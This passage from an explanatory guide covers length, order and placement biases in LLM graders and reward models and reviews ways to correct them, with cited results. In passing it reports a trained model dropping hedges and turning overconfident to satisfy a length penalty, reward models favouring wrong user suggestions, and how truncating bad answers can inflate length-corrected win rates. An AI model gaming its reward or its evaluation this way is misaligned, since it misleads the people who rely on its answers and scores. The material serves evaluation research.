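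Very short replies can also score poorly. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work together on medical answers. On the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional, its replies averaged a rubric score of 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest replies tended to leave out required items. The replies answered different questions, so length may not explain the whole difference, but scores don't seem to rise in a straight line with length. A fixed penalty per character could therefore be too harsh at some lengths and too mild at others.

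MDIA's developers then told their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average reply length fell from 4,383 to 2,789. This probably made the replies more pleasant to read. It also shows that developers will adjust their systems to suit a published penalty, as they do with a published checklist.

Another medical benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), sets the neutral length at the median of ten models' replies, which is 1,151 characters for standardised cases and 1,730 for real ones. With a straight-line penalty, unless scores hit a limit, changing the neutral length adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking, but it does matter if there is a pass mark. The benchmark also keeps any reply with a safety-critical error at zero, so a dangerous answer can't regain points by being brief.

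### Length in human marks and LLM marks

Essay studies compare the marks that people and LLMs give to the same work. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama mark school essays from the ASAP collection, on the usefulness of computers and on experiences of patience. People tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more linking words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes. Both LLMs marked more harshly than people did and seemed to take those mistakes into account.

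Marks were not strongly linked to length for either group, and the LLMs' marks agreed poorly with the human ones. The models are also very old by late 2026 standards. Still, if people give long, error-filled essays too much credit, a grader that treats length correctly will appear to mark those essays too low.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines which student responses LLMs tend to mark wrongly. Seventeen open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters graded two sets of science answers at temperature 0, using a reference answer and the same five labels as Deng and colleagues. The paper estimates how difficult each response was to grade from how many models graded it wrongly, adjusting for differences between the models and between the questions.

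The number of words in a response was almost unrelated to how hard it was to grade, with correlations of −0.008 and +0.050. Responses that followed less clearly from the reference answer were harder to grade, with correlations of −0.30 and −0.26.

These near-zero correlations don't rule out a preference for length, because Cong and colleagues measured how often the models were wrong, not whether they were too generous or too harsh. A grader that is too generous to long responses will make more mistakes on long responses that are wrong but fewer on long ones that are right, and the two effects can cancel out.

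To compare people with LLMs, a tester should give both the same padded copies. Each person should mark only one version of any answer. If duplicated text or a stock sentence also changes the human marks, the human average is no longer a safe standard for judging the grader's score shift, and the tester has to use the rubric to determine the correct shift.

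## Correcting a grader that responds to order, placement or length

A correction has to match the bias. Running each pair in both orders can reduce the effect of order, but a preference for padded answers needs a separate correction, such as a length adjustment. Most corrections also have drawbacks, and several published ones have reduced one bias while creating another.

### Grading in both orders

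Randomizing the order of each pair takes the least computation of any remedy for an order effect, and it was enough to keep the essay scores in LCES fairly accurate. When a result depends on a single comparison, it is safer to grade the pair in both orders, which takes twice as much computation.

If the grader gives each answer a mark, the tester can average the two results. Suppose that X deserves 7 and Y deserves 6, and an invented grader adds one mark to whichever answer it sees first:

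| Order | X | Y | Higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 8 | 6 | X |
| Y first | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 | X |

Averaging the scores from both orders restores the one-mark gap because each answer got the same first-place bonus once. If first place helped weak answers more than strong ones, some of the error would remain. Averaging over different orders of the rubric options relies on the same idea.

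If the grader only names a winner, there are no scores to average across the two orders. The usual rule is to keep a verdict that is the same in both orders and count everything else as a tie. Counting conflicting verdicts as a tie removes the contradiction but doesn't show which answer is better.

Soumik applied the rule to five graders on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always better. Agreement with the correct choice fell for all five, by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 11.1 for GPT-4o. Soumik attributes this to swapping throwing away correct verdicts, but it must throw away about as many wrong ones. When a grader picks X in one order and Y in the other, one of those verdicts is right, so a single call in a random order would be right half the time on such pairs. The rule records a tie instead, which gets no credit on LLMBar, so a grader that flips on 20% of pairs loses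 about 10 points without getting any worse at telling answers apart. The loss still matters to anyone who needs a winner from every pair, because they have to settle the ties some other way, for example by sending them to a human marker.

Ties help more when some pairs really are close. In a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, people called 24% ties, while four of the five graders called only 3% or 4% ties. Grading each pair in both orders raised those four graders' tie rates to between 13% and 21%, and their agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Apart from noise between runs, the rule can only turn a decided verdict into a tie, so nearly all of the gain must come from pairs that people also called ties.

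### A large gain in agreement

Soumik got better results by combining both orders with a prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis and a score on each of five criteria. The table shows agreement with people on the 400 MT-Bench pairs.

| Grader | Brief prompt | Both orders | Step-by-step analysis | Both orders, analysis and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
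| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Claude gained 11.5 points. 69 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. Swapping the order of the answers added only 0.8 points by itself, while the rubric alone added 2 and the analysis added about 7. Claude also had the most room to improve. With the brief prompt it called ties as often as people did, but evidently not on the same pairs. The fuller prompt also made its verdicts more consistent. Grading in both orders produced ties on 12% of pairs instead of 33%.

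The combination doesn't suit every grader or task. It made no detectable difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a test on 400 pairs could easily have missed a gain of less than 4 or 5 points. On LLMBar, all five graders did better with only the step-by-step analysis and a single answer order. Price is a poor guide to how well a grader will do. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result on MT-Bench at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude cost about 15 times as much.

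A grader can agree more with people without becoming less biased. The combination that gave Claude its 11.5-point gain also turned its slight preference for shorter answers into a slight preference for longer ones. Its preference for formatted text over the same content in plain prose rose from 0.68 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the formatted version always wins. None of the five graders had much overall preference for a position to begin with, so the gain can't have come from removing one. Claude may have compared the answers more carefully, or it may have come to share more of people's biases, which would also raise agreement.

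Soumik recommends a remedy for each model based on the same 400 pairs used to measure the gains. Picking the best of several remedies this way tends to overstate how well the chosen remedy will work on new answers.

### Telling the grader to ignore the feature

Adding a sentence such as "do not let the order influence you" to the prompt takes almost no effort, but it can make the bias worse. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across eight models, graders picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. When the answers were labelled (A) and (B), an instruction to avoid position biases increased the preference for the second answer by more than 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels, and in one fairly balanced setup it cut option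 A's share of choices to 26.6%.

One possible reason is that the instruction suggests a bias towards first place, and the model overcompensates. Whatever the reason, the practical problem is that the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Padolsey doesn't give the number of trials behind these figures, and the models are old, so the sizes may not hold for newer models. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" did somewhat better, reducing the preference by 4 to 7 points but often leaving a noticeable one.

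Instructions about length are no more dependable. The five 2026 graders that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding despite an instruction to ignore length. The instruction may have helped a little, but the researchers did not test the graders without it. A tester using such an instruction should run the same altered answers with and without it.

### Extracting what counts before grading

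If the grader gives the same statement more credit in one place than another, the tester can take the statement out of its place. One call to a model extracts the final answer, or every claim that bears on the rubric, and a separate call grades only the extract. For both versions of the mitochondria answer, with the sentence about ATP first or last, the grader would receive:

> Mitochondria make most of the cell's ATP.

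A grader that sees only the answer itself can't respond to its placement or to padding around it. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Taming Variability* when they check answers to factual questions. They compare only the "answer head" with the reference answers, and their LLM grader marks only the head, from 0 to 100. They say that this reduces bias from reasoning and length, but they offer the claim as a reason for the design, so a tester should check it before relying on it.

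Extraction can move the fault to an earlier step. A model that overlooks sentences in the middle of a long answer will leave them out of the extract, so the grader can't give credit for them. The extracting model may also tidy up a vague sentence until it deserves a mark that the student's own words didn't. And if it returns only one final answer, a student who wrote both "Madrid" and "Barcelona" may get full marks. To catch these problems, the tester should extract from both the original and the rearranged copy and compare the extracts before grading. They should also compare two extracts of the same unaltered answer, because models can break up identical text differently each time, as Gemma did with the Wikipedia passages.

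The larger drawback of grading an extract is that it leaves out the rest of the answer. If a student sets up a physics problem correctly but then makes an arithmetic slip, an extract of the final answer contains only the wrong result and none of the sound working. An extract of separate claims may keep the steps but lose the links between them, so the grader can't tell an argument from a list. In the nursing handover note, the order of the problems is part of what the examiner wants to mark.

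When both content and organisation count, the tester can mark them separately. If content is worth six marks and organisation two, the grader would score content from the extract and organisation from the full text. Placement could then distort only the two organisation marks, where it is supposed to matter.

Smaller changes to the scoring may also help, such as removing the score bands that seemed to widen Gemma's placement gap. The evidence for binary scoring, however, is weaker than its published success rates suggest.

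### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction for length adjusts the verdicts after grading. It comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a grader compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The grader, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

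Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the grader's verdicts:

probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* = logistic(*θ*m − *θ*b + *φ* × tanh(*D* / *s*) + (*ψ*m − *ψ*b) × *γ*x)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number *z* into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other parts are:

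- *θ*m − *θ*b, the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline;
- *D*, the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s*, the standard deviation of those differences;
- *φ*, how strongly length affects the verdict for this model;
- (*ψ*m − *ψ*b) × *γ*x, an allowance for how hard instruction *x* is.

The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an extremely long answer gains little more from its length than a long one. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

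Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, the instruction term is zero and *φ* is 1. On a question where the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is 68%. Without the length term, it is 50%, as it should be for two equally good models.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be brief or to give as much detail as possible:

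| Model | Win rate, brief → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, brief → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the variation for the first two models. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, it only reduced the gap between brief and detailed answers from about 14 or 15 points to 12, though this gap is smaller relative to their higher scores. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

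The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but the site's voters may favour longer answers themselves.

AlpacaEval's length correction needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, but AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

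A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to the answers' short length and predicts that the model would do well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps *φ* small unless the evidence for it is strong, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

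The correction also depends on how the regression measures length. AlpacaEval's term treats a difference of 20 tokens the same whether the answers are long or short. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, used a similar regression to correct its human votes for length and style, but divided the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens this gives 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, and for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it gives 20 / 60, or 0.33.

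### How much credit a length adjustment should remove

The same approach works for marks. The tester estimates how much the mark rises each time the length doubles, and takes that amount off:

adjusted mark = mark − slope × log₂(length / reference length)

Everything depends on where the slope comes from. Suppose that a tester pads some answers and finds that padding alone adds 0.10 marks per doubling. Among the students' own unaltered answers, however, each doubling of length goes with a rise of 0.50 marks. Now take an answer that is four times the reference length, which is two doublings, and that received 7 marks:

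| Source of the slope | Marks per doubling | Marks removed | Adjusted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded copies | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6.80 |
| Students' own answers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The two adjustments differ by 0.80 marks. Much of that difference is credit the student earned, because students who write more usually include more information. Correcting for length with a slope estimated from ordinary answers therefore removes credit for that information as well as any bonus for length.

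AlpacaEval's *φ* has the same problem because it is estimated from ordinary answers. The estimate assumes that when a model writes more on one question than on another of similar difficulty, the extra words don't make the answer better.

The padding slope is the better basis for a correction, but it depends on the kind of padding, as Walsh and Ivan found. Taking marks off every long answer is fair only if the grader gives every long answer the bonus. If it rewards only empty phrases, a student who used the extra space well loses 0.20 marks that the grader never added. This error is easier to accept in a ranking of models than in an exam result.

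A slope from ordinary answers is still useful for checking a ranking. In *NoeVera*, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) used one to check scores for NoeVera, a Microsoft research assistant that answers questions about running language models efficiently. After two LLM graders scored NoeVera and its competitors against a rubric, Guha Neogi and colleagues regressed each system's scores on the logarithm of response length, allowing for differences between tasks, and reported the predicted score at 1,240 words. The adjustment moved scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed no rankings. Since a slope like this usually removes too much credit, a ranking that stays the same after the adjustment probably doesn't depend on padding.

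### Repairing the model

Someone who can change a grader's internals can try to remove the bias at its source. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. The repair for length had four steps:

1. They took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had Llama 3.1 8B write verbose versions averaging 477 words.
2. They ran a reward model on every answer and recorded its final internal state, the long list of numbers from which it calculates the score.
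3. They subtracted the average state for concise answers from the average state for verbose ones. The result is a direction that stands for verbosity.
4. Whenever the model scored a new answer, they removed the part of its state that lay along that direction.

If *h* is the state and *p* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired state is

*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

With only two numbers, a direction of (1, 0) and a state of (3, 4) would leave (0, 4).

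To test the correction, Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one of about 184 words. A model whose scores did not depend on length would do this equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Verbose correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
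| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised verbose answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length during training. The repair recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of them and did almost no harm on concise answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

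DeBERTa, the oldest, had the opposite fault. Its accuracy was 83.7% before the repair, but no better than chance once the repair removed its preference for longer answers. It could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in this test, and had scored well only because the correct answers happened to be longer. A fall in accuracy after a repair can therefore be a sign that the repair worked.

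Fein and colleagues also tried to correct a bias towards the position of the correct option within a multiple-choice question. This differs from the order of two answers in a pairwise comparison, because the reward model scores one response at a time. For DeBERTa, the spread in accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 percentage points to 4.3 on mathematics questions. Skywork-Llama-8B's spread hardly changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a list, the correction sometimes made the bias worse. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap between the first and last positions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, grew from 3.3 points to 5.5.

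The length correction only slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. No model lost more than 2.2 points. Fein and colleagues had set the threshold for an acceptable loss at 5 points, which is generous.

The method worked less well on some biases. Reward models tend to favour a response that agrees with an answer the user has suggested, even a wrong one. On one set of questions, the repair reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced how often the model accepted correct suggestions, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with useful information, so removing that direction removes both. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular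 language models, and Fein and colleagues found no simple direction they could remove to correct this.

Like PINE, the repair only works for people who have access to the model's internals.

### A corrected bias can come back as another one

Correcting one bias in a grader can introduce another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to earn high scores from a reward model, subtracting a penalty for length from each score. With the strongest penalty, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model also began to express more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The likely explanation is that hedges add words and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so the easiest way for the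 model to shorten its responses was to leave out the hedges.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested an earlier published correction for length. With all the answers pooled, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the correction left all four newer models favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. The repair from *One Bias After Another* did better in the same re-test, though it made results worse for one of the five models.

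They prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of test answers can rule out this kind of substitution, because the harm appears in the answers that the corrected grader later selects or encourages. When a grader's scores will be used to train a model or pick the best of many answers, the tester must therefore also examine the resulting answers. A simple way is to generate, say, 64 answers to each question, have the grader pick one before the correction and one after, and compare the picks for accuracy, length and expressed confidence.

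### Retesting after a correction

For any of these corrections, the procedure is short:

1. **Fix one thing.** Change the prompt, the calculation or the model, but only one of them, so that the cause of any improvement is clear.
2. **Retest on new altered answers.** The old ones helped to choose the fix, so they will flatter it. Include alterations for the features that seemed fine before.
3. **Check that real differences in quality still register.** Use answers with planted errors or missing content, whose scores ought to fall.
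4. **Repeat all of this after any change of model or prompt.**

Suppose that a tester rewrites a prompt to stop a grader rewarding padding, and gets these average score shifts on new answers:

| Alteration | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Key sentence moved to the end | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Planted error | −1.20 | −0.60 |

The tester should probably keep the old prompt and try something else. The new prompt did better on the padding test, but with it the grader responds more to placement and takes off only half as much for an error as it did before.

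A tester can easily miss a change of model. Soumik requested several graders by general names such as "gpt-4o", which a developer can point to a newer version at any time. A tester should request a dated version where the developer offers one, record it with the results, and regularly run a small fixed set of altered answers to catch unannounced changes.
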